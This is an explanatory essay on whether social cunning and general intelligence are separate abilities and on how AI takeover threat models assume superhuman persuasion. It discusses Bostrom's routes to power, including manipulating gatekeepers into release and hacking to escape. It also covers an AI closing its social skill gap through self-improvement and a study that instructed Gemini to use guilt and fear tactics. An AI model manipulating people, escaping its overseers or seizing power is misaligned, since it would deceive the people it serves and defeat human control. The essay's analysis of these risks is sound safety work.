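# Social cunning and general intelligence: whether they are separate abilities, and what AI threat models assume about them

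## What is being compared, and four meanings of "separate"

General intelligence is the ability to learn and to solve problems across many domains. Social cunning is skill at getting people to do what one wants by reading them, persuading or deceiving them, and planning around their reactions. Psychologists have disagreed since 1904 about how far mental abilities are one thing or many, and people who study the dangers of AI now face the same question. Many of their threat models (step-by-step accounts of how harm could happen and what it would require) include an AI system that is better than humans at science or engineering and also, often with little further argument, more socially cunning.

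If an AI system could prove theorems that no mathematician can, might it still be bad at persuading a hospital's seven-member budget committee? To win the vote, it would have to work out that the chair has already promised the money elsewhere and that two members will side with whoever speaks last. Proving theorems gives no obvious practice in that. But working out what the members want and what they will do next is itself a problem, and a good enough general problem-solver ought to be able to solve it.

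In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI systems that far exceed human intellect, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that people imagine such a system as "a very clever but nerdy human being". He attributed this to the computers people know, which are good at calculation and oblivious to social context, and to the fact that the people who work well with computers tend to be nerds. Part of this reasoning no longer holds, because language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing, converse fluently. Whether they could also win over a committee depends on what one counts as social cunning and what one means by calling it separate.

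### The four parts of social cunning

A negotiator who wants to buy a warehouse cheaply for her employer has to read the seller. He mentions a loan twice and keeps asking how soon her firm could pay, so she concludes that he needs the money by the end of the month. She is using what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to work out what another agent believes, wants and intends. If she also picks up on the strain in his voice, she is drawing on emotional intelligence, the ability to perceive, understand and manage emotions. Next she has to persuade him, which means changing what he believes or does, so she presents her low offer as quick and certain. She also plans around his reactions. She expects him to ring a rival bidder as soon as she leaves, so she makes the offer late on Friday, when the rival's office has closed, and has it expire on Monday morning.

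The remaining question is how far she is willing to exploit him. She could invent a second warehouse and say that her firm is about to buy it instead. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as persuasion that gets around a person's capacity to reason, by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Inventing the warehouse would be deception, a special case of manipulation in which someone deliberately causes a false belief. Her "quick and certain" offer is honest persuasion if her firm really can pay quickly.

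Reading, persuading and planning are capabilities, meaning things the negotiator can do, while willingness to exploit is a propensity, meaning something she tends to do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes the two by citing a philosophical account on which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". By that standard, a scrupulous negotiator who has never lied may still be very good at lying.

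Researchers who test AI systems use the same division. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists 28 propensities, including Machiavellianism, which it groups with altruism and cooperativeness. *Climbing the Dark Ladder* (2025) describes people with this personality trait as emotionally cold, contemptuous of others and "willing to exploit them".

Capabilities and propensities also call for different mathematical models. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) starts from a standard model in psychological testing, in which a test-taker with ability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty b with probability σ(a(θ − b)). Here σ is an S-shaped curve rising from 0 to 1 and a sets its steepness, so more ability always raises the chance of success. For a propensity, where θ is the strength of the tendency, the paper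 multiplies a rising curve by a falling one, σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), and rescales the result so that it peaks at 1. This gives a hill-shaped curve, with success likely only when the tendency lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. For example, a negotiator can do badly by never pressing an advantage and so paying too much, or by cheating everybody until nobody is left to negotiate with.

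Romero-Alvarado and colleagues suggest that an AI system with high communication skill but a low tendency to manipulate will succeed less often at persuasion. This is plausible, but experiments by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind support it only partly. They assigned 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India either to talk with the company's Gemini 3 Pro model or to read static cards, on questions of public policy, finance or health. In one version of the conversation, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to guilt or fear. In the other, they gave it a hidden goal but no such instruction. On public policy, the only domain where they counted the tactics, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one in the first version and 8.8% in the second. Despite this more than threefold difference, the two versions did not differ significantly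 in how often they changed beliefs or behaviour on policy. The manipulative version did better on one measure in finance and one in health, so a willingness to manipulate may sometimes help.

In humans, too, being eager to manipulate others is poor evidence of being good at it. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* (Michels, 2021) pooled 143 studies, which yielded 15 results on Machiavellianism, and found no meaningful link between that trait and intelligence. *The relationship between emotional intelligence and the dark triad personality traits* (Miao, Humphrey and colleagues, 2018) found that more Machiavellian people do somewhat worse on tests of emotional intelligence. However, *Grandiose narcissism associates with higher cognitive performance under stress* cites a later meta-analysis that does link Machiavellianism with fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar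 problems.

### The g factor and factor loadings

Arguments about whether social skill is part of intelligence rely heavily on the statistics of mental tests. The basic statistic is the correlation between two scores, a number from −1 to 1. A correlation of 1 means both scores rank people in the same order, while 0 means one score doesn't help predict the other.

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolchildren's performance in six areas and found that every pair correlated positively. French correlated with mathematics at 0.67, and mathematics with music at 0.51. Even telling musical pitches apart correlated with mathematics at 0.45. Spearman explained this by proposing that a single general ability enters into all mental performance. The statistical factor that accounts for such positive correlations is now called the g factor, and a test's correlation with it is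 called the test's factor loading.

If two tests have nothing in common except g, the correlation between them should be close to the product of their loadings. In Spearman's data, mathematics had a loading of 0.750 and music 0.646. Their product is 0.48, close to the observed correlation of 0.51. Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variation in its scores that is associated with g, which is 56% for mathematics and 42% for music.

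This check often fails. When a group of Scots took a standard adult intelligence test, two of its puzzles, one about copying patterns with blocks and one about assembling cut-up objects, had g loadings of 0.70 and 0.56. If the puzzles shared only g, their correlation would be the product of those loadings, 0.39. It was 0.58, so they share something else too, presumably a narrower skill with shapes and space. An ability can therefore be partly general and partly separate. For social skill, we need to know both how strongly tests of it load on g and whether they correlate with one another more than those loadings predict. A substantial loading alone would settle little, since the average mental test has a loading of about 0.60.

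The g factor also describes differences among people in a population, not a component that anyone has located inside a mind. Spearman's critic Godfrey Thomson showed that the same pattern of correlations could arise without any general ability, if each test draws on a large sample of small independent mental processes and the samples overlap. A human factor also does not transfer to a machine. Bostrom imagines learning that a future AI has an IQ of 6,455. Nobody would know what it could do, because it might consist of special-purpose algorithms that excel at intelligence-test questions and can do little else.

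### Four meanings of "separate"

Someone who calls general intelligence and social cunning separate may mean that people who are high on one need not be high on the other. Correlations between test scores are direct evidence about this claim, but even a correlation of zero would not prove that different mechanisms produce the two abilities. For example, the same learning ability could lie behind both, but teenagers who spend more of their limited time on algebra have less for parties. Across the whole population, that trade-off could cancel the correlation the shared ability would otherwise produce.

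The claim may instead be about mechanism, meaning that the two abilities rely on different processes in a brain or neural network. Even if that is true, an AI need not acquire one ability long before the other. Sight and hearing depend on different organs, and babies have both. A language model trains on mathematics textbooks and novels in the same run, so it could improve at proofs and at reading people in the same month, even if separate parts of the network handled them. Conversely, one mechanism could produce two skills years apart if one skill is much easier to practice. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, but testing whether a pitch would win over a committee requires presenting it to one.

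Many AI forecasters have timing in mind. They want to know whether there will be a period when AI systems do brilliant engineering but cannot persuade anyone, or the reverse. Such a gap would be weak evidence about how either ability leads to power. For example, a system could become outstanding at commercial work and, five years later, at persuasion. Both skills might still bring it influence in the same way, by inducing people to give it money, access and authority.

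Finally, "separate" can refer to routes to power. An engineer can gain power by building a weapon that nobody else has, and a demagogue by winning over a crowd. These routes differ even if both talents come from one general ability and develop at the same time.

Much confusion comes from treating these claims as interchangeable. Human test scores mainly measure differences among people, while threat models depend on when AI acquires each ability and how it could gain power. A psychologist who reports that social and general ability correlate in humans does not contradict a forecaster who expects AI to master physics long before politics. Reading people, persuading them and planning are also different capabilities, so each of the four claims could hold for one and fail for another.

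### Bostrom's six superpowers

Bostrom thought IQ was uninformative about what an AI could achieve in the world, so in the sixth chapter of *Superintelligence* he listed six strategically important tasks instead. The list is a useful inventory of routes to power.

| Task | Skills it takes | What it could bring an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | AI programming, research on improving cognition | Higher intelligence for itself |
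| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting, setting priorities | Distant goals; victory over intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Modelling people's psychology, persuading and manipulating them | Human recruits; release by its gatekeepers; influence over states and organisations |
| Hacking | Finding and exploiting security flaws | Computing power, money, escape, control of infrastructure |
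| Technology research | Designing advanced technologies | Military force, surveillance, space colonisation |
| Economic productivity | Any intellectual work that earns money | Wealth with which to buy influence and resources |

A system that excels enough at one of these tasks has what Bostrom calls a superpower. For intelligence amplification, technology research and economic productivity, the system must substantially exceed the rest of civilisation combined. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, applies that test to all six tasks. Bostrom's wording is looser for strategizing, social manipulation and hacking, where the skill must be high compared with that of strategic rivals, of the people the system is trying to influence, or of security experts. On the looser test, an AI needs to be far more skilled than the people it is trying to influence, but need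 not outdo all the world's diplomats and advertisers combined. Bostrom adds that only one agent at a time can hold a given superpower. This follows from the stricter test but not obviously from the looser one, since two AI systems could both be far more skilled than the people they are trying to influence.

The warehouse negotiator's skills fall under more than one of these headings. Reading people and persuading them belong to social manipulation, but planning around their reactions is mostly strategizing, so a system might be able to persuade any individual it met and still be unable to run a campaign. Willingness to exploit people is not on the list, because Bostrom was listing capabilities and left motivation to a later chapter.

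Bostrom thought it unclear whether an AI could have some of these superpowers for long without the rest. A very large collective of human-like minds might have unmatched economic productivity but not be especially good at strategy. A specialised engineering AI might invent revolutionary technology and be useless at everything else. Bostrom doubted the second case, because an engineer has to interpret what clients ask for, foresee how designs will behave in use, and procure materials.

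People hold four competing views on how social cunning relates to general intelligence and to power. The first is that social skill is part of general intelligence, or at least something that a sufficiently intelligent system could develop for itself. The second is that intelligence beyond the human level would add little power over people, however much it added in mathematics or engineering. The third is that AI systems will become superhuman at persuasion before they become superhuman at most other things. The fourth is that an AI's influence depends mainly on how much access, authority and trust people give it.

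## The view that social skill is part of general intelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, counts social skill as part of intelligence. In his essay "The Power of Intelligence" (2007), he complained that people say professional success takes more than intelligence "as if charisma resided in the kidneys, rather than the brain". Many people associate intelligence with a chess grandmaster who lacks social skills, and he thinks this leads them to underrate AI. He instead uses ordinary humans as his example of intelligence. Our ancestors had no armour, claws or venom, yet their descendants built nuclear weapons and learned to edit DNA. Humans also invented money and guns, so Yudkowsky is unconvinced when people ask where an AI would get funds or say that intelligence is no match for a gun.

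Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the argument in *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that many of the most successful people are charismatic politicians, chief executives and pop stars, and that nerds don't run the world. But by "intelligence" they mean what separates humans from mice, rather than nerds from jocks. It includes the ability to walk on the moon, move a crowd to tears and aim a rifle.

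### What separates humans from mice

The argument is that charisma and engineering skill both come from processes in the brain, and that humans have far more of both than mice do. A sufficiently advanced AI would have everything that separates human brains from mouse brains, so it would also have charisma.

Charisma can depend on the brain without being the same ability as engineering. The brain also controls balance, but people don't expect a good mathematician to have exceptional balance. Bostrom points out that some autistic people have striking difficulties with social cognition but function well in other ways, and that people with congenital amusia cannot recognise a simple tune but are otherwise normal. He concludes that human talents require specialised neural circuitry as well as general intelligence.

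Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that they don't need a single mechanism. If charisma results from physical processes in the brain, engineers or a training process could in principle reproduce it. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks machines can never be charming, but it doesn't show that a machine good at mathematics will be charming too. For that, the argument relies partly on a definition, since *If Anyone Builds It* defines the AI it is about as artificial "everything-that-separates-human-brains-from-mouse-brains". A company could still build a system that fell outside this definition because it proved theorems brilliantly but could not win over a hospital's budget committee.

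The comparison with mice is more useful against people who have met shy engineers and charming people who failed algebra, and who infer that social and technical ability have little to do with each other. Height matters in basketball, but it may do little to predict who scores most among professional players, because nearly all of them are tall. Similarly, nearly all humans have vastly more social and technical ability than any mouse, so a weak correlation between the two abilities among humans would be compatible with one cause behind the whole gap between humans and mice.

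A common cause is only one possibility, though. Humans differ from mice in many ways at once, and comparing the two species cannot show which of those differences have to occur together. For example, humans also enjoy puns and believe in ghosts, but an AI could presumably be very capable without doing either.

### Indirect reach

Bostrom has a second argument, which would work even if social and technical ability had nothing in common. He distinguishes a system's direct reach, which is what it can do with the abilities it has, from its indirect reach, which includes what it could do after building new ones. *Superintelligence 5*, an earlier summary from the online reading group on his book, explains that different kinds of superintelligence are especially good at different tasks but have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually create the others. Bostrom argues that if the nerdy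 machine is good enough at improving AI, it can build itself whatever abilities it lacks, including empathy and political acumen.

A system that is excellent at AI research but tactless might notice that suppliers have stopped answering its emails. It could then train a new version of itself on millions of negotiation records, test several variants, and keep the one that gets the most replies.

For this to work, the system must be better at AI research than the people who built it, or at least good enough to make progress without them. Bostrom thinks this skill is closely related to mathematics, programming and engineering, so a socially inept system could plausibly have it. The system also needs computing power, data and the freedom to change itself. If it has to ask people for these, it may already need the social skill it is trying to acquire. Bostrom's scenario largely avoids this problem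 because the AI's human programmers want it to improve and do most of the early work themselves. A company that sells AI systems would probably also want to make them more tactful.

The system must also be able to learn social skill from the material it has. Suppliers reply slowly, and their replies depend on much besides the wording of an email. The system could practise on simulated people instead, but if whatever built the simulation misunderstands people, the system may learn the same misunderstandings. Records of real conversations and large numbers of users would help.

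Finally, the system needs time to develop the abilities it lacks. Bostrom says that if it has no competitors, its starting abilities matter little above some minimum, because it can plan how to acquire the others. If it has competitors, they may exploit its weaknesses before it corrects them.

Bostrom leaves open how long a superintelligence would need to close a gap between its technical and social skills. He counts present-day humanity as having the same indirect reach as a superintelligence, supposing that humans will eventually build one. He adds that a superintelligence would get there faster than we would, but because indirect reach applies equally to both, we can't infer from it whether the gap would last a week or a century. He expected that there might be such a gap. A seed AI, his term for an early system designed to improve itself, might for a while have roughly the strengths and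 weaknesses of an "IQ nerd".

Bostrom thinks that a system that started with exceptional strategic and social abilities, rather than technical ones, could also acquire the rest, for example by arranging for human researchers to concentrate on improving it. Indirect reach therefore supports the view that an AI strong in any one area could later become strong in the others.

### Social life as the origin of intellect

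Some evolutionary theorists suspect a closer connection than this. In *The social function of intellect*, the British psychologist Humphrey (1976) asked why apes are so much cleverer than their lives seem to require. He had spent two months watching gorillas in the Virunga mountains of central Africa, where they did little but eat, sleep and play. Chimpanzees fish for termites with a probe, which looks more demanding, but he thought they learned this by trial and error or by copying one another, without having to reason it out.

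Humphrey found a clue in the monkey cages at his Cambridge laboratory. The cages contained almost no objects, and he worried that the monkeys' minds would suffer. Then he noticed that the monkeys had one another to think about. An infant was pestering its mother, two adolescents were play-fighting, and a female was trying to sidle up to a male who was grooming another female.

Humphrey compared social life to chess. An animal that wants to change another's behaviour has to consider how the other might respond, what it could do about each response, and so on. Its rivals belong to the same breeding population, so if animals that outwit others leave more offspring, the next generation will be cleverer on average and harder to outwit. Humphrey called this an evolutionary "ratchet" and suggested that it would stop only when intelligence became a burden, for example because social arguments took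 too long to settle. He believed that essentially the same intelligence later produced philosophy and science.

Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten's 1988 edited book *Machiavellian Intelligence* gave this line of thought its usual name. The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis is that primate intelligence evolved largely to deal with other primates. Despite the name, this intelligence does not require a Machiavellian personality, since an animal also needs to predict others to cooperate with them.

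If Humphrey was right, the intelligence people use for physics evolved to handle social life, and it would be odd to treat social skill as an optional part of intelligence. He therefore predicted that a good laboratory test of social skill should also work as a test of high-level intelligence. He also expected species with more complex societies to be more intelligent, but named two apparent exceptions: wolves, which have complex societies but perhaps not the intelligence to match, and orangutans, which are intelligent but not very social. He thought nobody could settle the question without agreed measures of social complexity and intelligence.

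Even if social life did drive the growth of intelligence, evolution might have produced a better general reasoner, as Humphrey supposed, or it might have added specialised skills for following a gaze and guessing at intentions. Humphrey himself thought that social origins had left human reasoning lopsided, which would make it less than perfectly general. He gave the example of a gambler who keeps betting on red after repeated losses, as though the roulette wheel were a person who would eventually give in to his persistence.

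### Children and apes on the same tests

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to 105 German children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans to find out whether humans have more general ability than other apes or a set of special social abilities. The children were two and a half years old and had been talking for about a year, but had not yet learned mathematics or writing at school. The apes lived in sanctuaries in Africa and a care centre in Indonesia, and had grown up in close contact with people. A human experimenter tested each participant individually for a total of three to five hours over several days.

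Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward as it moved, choosing the larger of two quantities, or using a stick to reach something. The other six were social, such as copying a demonstrated solution, following someone's gaze, or working out what a person was trying and failing to do. The table gives the average percentage of correct responses.

| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
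|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | **68** | **68** | **59** |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All social tasks** | **74** | **36** | **33** |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Theory of mind | 65 | 40 | 36 |

The children tied with the chimpanzees on the physical tasks and scored twice as high on the social ones. If humans simply had more of one ability that helps with every kind of problem, the children should have done better on both. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved specialised social skills, which children then use to learn everything else from the people around them. They also noted that domestic dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones, which is difficult to explain if both kinds of task measure a single ability.

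However, the averages exaggerate the contrast because two short tasks affect them heavily. One is the stick task, which each participant attempted only once. Only 23% of the children succeeded, compared with 74% of the chimpanzees, though the children did better on all three of the other causality tasks. The other is the social learning task, which had only three trials and was the only measure of social learning. Without these two tasks, the same averaging method puts the children ahead by about 5 percentage points on physical tasks and 20 on social ones, instead of 0 and 38, so the human advantage is still mostly but not entirely social.

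Herrmann and colleagues offered another explanation, that humans may have a broad talent for understanding hidden causes. The causality tasks on which the children did better required them to infer something they couldn't see, for example from the noise a hidden reward made. Other people's beliefs and intentions are also hidden causes, so social and physical reasoning would both depend on this talent. But the researchers suspected that it evolved first for understanding people and spread to physical problems later.

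Two-year-olds are also a poor guide to how adult humans compare with chimpanzees. Adults are far better than chimpanzees at physical problems, so the study doesn't undermine Yudkowsky's comparison between people and mice. It does challenge the idea that humans got so far ahead through a uniform increase in one ability.

The tests also covered only part of social cunning. They measured how well participants read people and learned from them, but no task required them to deceive or persuade anyone. In the closest task, participants gestured to an experimenter to obtain a hidden reward, and the three species scored almost the same, at 72%, 74% and 73%. A species could have specialised skills for learning from others without having one for manipulating them.

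### Shared knowledge as an alternative explanation

Yudkowsky and Bostrom both treat human dominance over other animals as evidence of what intelligence can do. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, wonders whether a supercomputer might instead be to us as an elephant is to a mouse. Katja Grace accepts that something about humans made them powerful but doubts that it was individual intelligence. In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), which critiques the argument that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, she attributes human power mainly to people sharing their discoveries and accumulating them over generations.

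Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob owes this to other people's discoveries and to institutions that let strangers cooperate, such as banks. Without these, Grace writes, human-level intelligence gets you almost nothing: "A piece of rope after millions of lifetimes." Similarly, she notes that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. By this reasoning, we should not expect an AI somewhat cleverer than von Neumann to invent more than a whole society can.

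One reply is that the ability to absorb a culture is itself a product of the brain. The chimpanzees in the sanctuaries were surrounded by human culture, yet when an experimenter showed them how to solve a problem, they succeeded only 10% of the time. Bostrom similarly says that greater intelligence lets humans pass on culture more efficiently. But a participant in the *Superintelligence 8* discussion asked why this should be attributed to general intelligence, when the cause could be improvements specific to storing and communicating information. The scores reported by Herrmann and colleagues give this suspicion some support, since the children were furthest ahead in social learning.

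Another participant pointed out that Stone Age humans had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did. This suggests humans had a large advantage long before banks or the internet. But it doesn't show whether that advantage came from intelligence or culture, because those humans relied on clothing, fire and stone tools, which most of them presumably learned to make from others.

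Grace largely concedes the reply that matters most for AI. An AI system can read much of what humanity has written down, and her best guess is that AI systems will easily surpass people at extracting information from it and at coordinating with one another. Bostrom imagines a billion copies of a program pooling everything they have learned each hour, which would be more like a society than like von Neumann. Some knowledge would still be hard to get, because people also learn by copying habits and working alongside others, and a factory can embody know-how that nobody has written down. How much AI systems could do with their knowledge would also depend on the roles people allowed them.

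Grace's objection therefore weakens the connection between power and social cunning, but does little to show that AI systems would be weak. If shared knowledge made humans dominant, the social skills that mattered most were learning from others and cooperating with them, and outwitting them may have mattered much less. An AI could acquire most of humanity's knowledge by reading, without any ability to charm people.

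### What follows about the order of abilities

Proponents of this view mostly accept that social and technical ability are separate in the sense that some people have one without the other. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that nerds and pop stars differ, and deny only that this limits what an AI could become. Proponents agree less about the mechanism than they appear to. The remark about kidneys is compatible with any number of specialised circuits in the brain, and Bostrom expects such circuits to exist. Humphrey thought a single intelligence served both politics and science, but the tests on children and apes suggest that at least some human social skills are specialised.

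The case is much stronger against the idea that technical brilliance and influence over people are permanently separate routes to power. If a physical system can learn social skill, and an AI is good at improving AI, then the AI's early social awkwardness gives no lasting protection, and a safety plan should not rely on it.

The view that social skill is part of general intelligence does not determine whether an AI will acquire social or technical skill first. According to Humphrey, and to Herrmann and colleagues, social skills came early in human evolution and science came much later. Bostrom's seed AI would learn programming first and politics later. A language model learns from novels and textbooks together, so it follows neither order. A forecaster could accept nearly everything that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bostrom say about intelligence and still expect ten years in which AI systems are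 superb engineers but mediocre persuaders. The forecaster would only have to add that persuasion is harder to learn than engineering.

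## The view that more intelligence adds little power over people

Some of Bostrom's critics think AI systems would gain little from mastering persuasion, because people are so stubborn and unpredictable that extra intelligence soon stops helping anyone who wants to influence them. If the critics are right, an AI could be as far above us in mathematics as we are above mice, yet win the hospital committee's vote only slightly more often than a capable administrator would. This differs from the view that persuasion is hard to learn, which still allows for AI systems to master it one day.

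### Elephants, mice and manipulators

Davis's *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a review of Bostrom's book, compares a supercomputer to an elephant among mice. Bostrom had pointed out that a fairly small increase in the size and complexity of the brain gave humans spectacular power. Davis answered that a much larger increase before humans appeared brought no such power. Elephants, for example, have far bigger brains than mice but do not govern them.

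This view is a fair objection to anyone who expects power to rise in step with intelligence. For most of evolutionary history, power barely rose as intelligence increased, and then it rose sharply. That history offers little reassurance, because nobody knows whether further gains in intelligence will add a little power or a lot. An online response, *Comments on Ernest Davis’s comments on Bostrom’s Superintelligence*, accuses Davis of confusing intelligence with brain size. It proposes splitting intelligence into resources, such as hardware, speed and knowledge, and abilities, such as strategizing and social manipulation, then asking which resources improve which abilities. The answer could well differ between physics and politics.

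Davis wrote that greater speed only saves time, since a slower machine can do the same work if you are willing to wait. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation, thought that saving time was the danger. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* cites Bostrom's estimate that physics allows a mind at least a million times faster than a human brain. At that speed, an AI scientist could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and 2,700 years in a day, a much larger advantage than an elephant has over a mouse.

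MIRI concedes that a scientist who needs a particle accelerator has to wait for someone to build it. Other people can cause the same kind of delay. An AI could spend the equivalent of a century preparing for a hospital committee that meets once a month, but it would still have to wait for the next meeting to learn whether it had understood the chair. Speed would help more if the AI used it to hold thousands of conversations at once.

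Davis also complained that Bostrom's AI acquires social abilities "just by virtue of its superintelligence". This is a little unfair, because Bostrom's idea of indirect reach does provide a mechanism, though one that takes effort. MIRI leaves open whether an AI that rapidly improved its own programming ability would also get better at psychology, or whether such abilities would "lag far behind". It expects advanced AI to have uneven abilities, favouring electrical engineering over impressionist painting because engineering serves almost any goal. By that reasoning, an AI would also have cause to work on persuasion, though it might still find persuasion hard to learn.

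Davis pointed out that a master manipulator has to understand what people consider moral, because someone who seems completely amoral will struggle to win anyone over. He concluded that if an AI can understand human morality, getting it to behave morally should not be very difficult technically. He suggested that programmers could choose some admirable people who have died and tell the AI to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of.

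MIRI replied that an AI could understand morality without becoming moral, just as a person can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them. A successful swindler knows what an honest person would say. But Davis's observation does imply that social cunning is harder to achieve, because a system that saw morality as a list of odd human rules would probably give itself away in a long negotiation.

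### Short-term and long-term goals

Davis doubted that power keeps growing with intelligence, but he did not explain what would stop it. In 2022 the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman proposed an explanation in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They accept that AI will surpass humans in many technical and creative fields, including hacking and marketing. They also accept, for the sake of argument, that someone will build an AI that can carry out plans over several years, but they deny that it would be much better at this than people with AI tools.

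They call a goal short-term if it leads to a product that others can judge on its own merits, such as a computer program, a scientific paper or a design for a bridge. The bridge may have to stand for a century, but engineers can test the design's stability before anyone builds it. A goal is long-term if nobody can be confident that a strategy was good until they have seen its results. Examples include making a company as valuable as possible in ten years' time and taking over the world.

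The boundary is unclear. One reader objected that the mathematician Richard Hamilton had outlined a proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before Grigori Perelman completed it. The reader added that many companies think mainly about the next quarter and many politicians about the next election.

Barak and Edelman's most important point is that an AI trying to take control would be competing against people who already used other AI systems to write software, find security flaws and detect misinformation. To win, it would need an advantage that those people couldn't get from their own tools. Barak and Edelman imagine one firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers, and another run entirely by AI. Both firms have superhuman engineers, so the all-AI firm can pull ahead only through better leadership.

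### The prediction horizon

Leaders choose between strategies by predicting the results of each, and Barak and Edelman argue that intelligence improves these predictions less the further ahead they look. In weather forecasting, for example, a large computer model predicts tomorrow's weather much better than a simple rule of thumb does. But for a particular day three months from now, extra skill, data and computing power add almost nothing, and even the best forecaster can do little better than quote the seasonal average, which anyone can look up.

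Barak and Edelman think companies and countries behave similarly, because they consist of many people who react to one another and are hard to predict even individually. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to focus on questions that are too hard for a rule of thumb but not impossible to answer.

Reducing the initial error in a forecast can bring steeply diminishing returns. If the error doubles every week, an AI that starts with a thousandth of its rivals' error can forecast only about ten weeks further ahead than they can, because doubling ten times multiplies the error by 1,024. To gain another ten weeks, it would have to start with a millionth of their error.

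However, ten weeks could be plenty, because a small lead can be enough to win a contest where the winner takes everything. One critic of the essay noted that an army able to forecast the weather just one day further ahead than its enemy might gain a major advantage.

Planners also often don't need long-range forecasts. An AI trying to win over the hospital committee doesn't need to know in January what the chair will say in November. It can make a small gain, see how people respond and adjust. Another critic observed that wealth and technology have kept growing over long periods, so an AI could prepare for almost any distant goal just by accumulating resources. Barak replied that the predictable part of the future is usually simple, and that complicated strategies are more sensitive to noise. If so, humans can follow the same simple strategies, and whoever carries out the many small steps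 better will win. Barak and Edelman expect AI to excel at that kind of work, so humans could keep up only by giving most of it to AI.

### The AI chief executive and the AI adviser

Barak and Edelman use their main thought experiment to examine how much a company would have to hand over to an AI. An AI adviser recommends a decision and explains how it would improve something people can measure. For example, it might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share. Humans make the decision and can check a few months later whether the share has grown.

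An AI chief executive might follow a strategy that has no short explanation, like a chess program that sacrifices its queen because of what will happen many moves later. The company would have to trust the AI blindly until the end, because it would benefit only if it followed the whole strategy. Barak and Edelman see little to no evidence that such strategies would work outside games, and they doubt that a sensible board of directors would agree to one. They also cite Swedish data in which chief executives and politicians score lower on ability tests than doctors, which they take as a sign that leadership depends less on raw processing power.

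Critics replied that the human chief executive would become a bottleneck. A person who read reports all day might get through a thousand pages, and only after other people had condensed the information. An AI could read the company's raw records and notice patterns missing from any summary. The chief executive could keep up by approving whatever the AI advisers recommend, but then AI would effectively be running the company. A company whose chief executive insists on understanding every decision may lose to a competitor that lets AI decide without that check.

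In the same discussion, Barak argued that people choose leaders less for their cognitive ability than for how much they seem to share their voters' or employees' interests, and that an AI would have to overcome a lot of prejudice. This may well be true, but arguing that people may refuse to let an intelligent machine lead is different from arguing that intelligence is of little use to a leader.

Chess suggests that human leaders with AI advisers might not keep up with AIs acting alone. Barak and Edelman note that in the 1990s and 2000s, teams of humans and chess programs consistently beat programs playing alone. They know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the humans would contribute nothing. They answer that society is much less predictable than chess. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* similarly argues that nobody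 could be clever enough to understand and control large social systems perfectly. But winning an election doesn't require perfect control of a society.

### Long tasks since 2022

Part of the essay was about how companies train AI, and it can be tested against events since 2022. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error and receives a reward when it succeeds. Barak and Edelman argued that this becomes very difficult when the reward comes only after many steps. If each step has a probability p of leading to a dead end, the chance of getting through H steps is (1 − p)^H. When p is 5%, the chance is 60% for ten steps but only 0.6% for a hundred, so the system would rarely succeed at a long task and would have little to learn from. In 2022, reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games and other simple settings.

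AI systems have since become much better at long tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures this by a model's "time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a horizon of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later.

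METR published new measurements in November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. The trend is more certain than the lengths themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that systematic errors in the human completion times could change a model's time horizon, the length of task it can finish, by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%.

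Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes progress in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning. The obstacle that Barak and Edelman called fundamental has therefore proved much less serious in those fields than they suggested. One reason is that their formula treats every mistake as final, whereas an AI can fix a program that fails a test.

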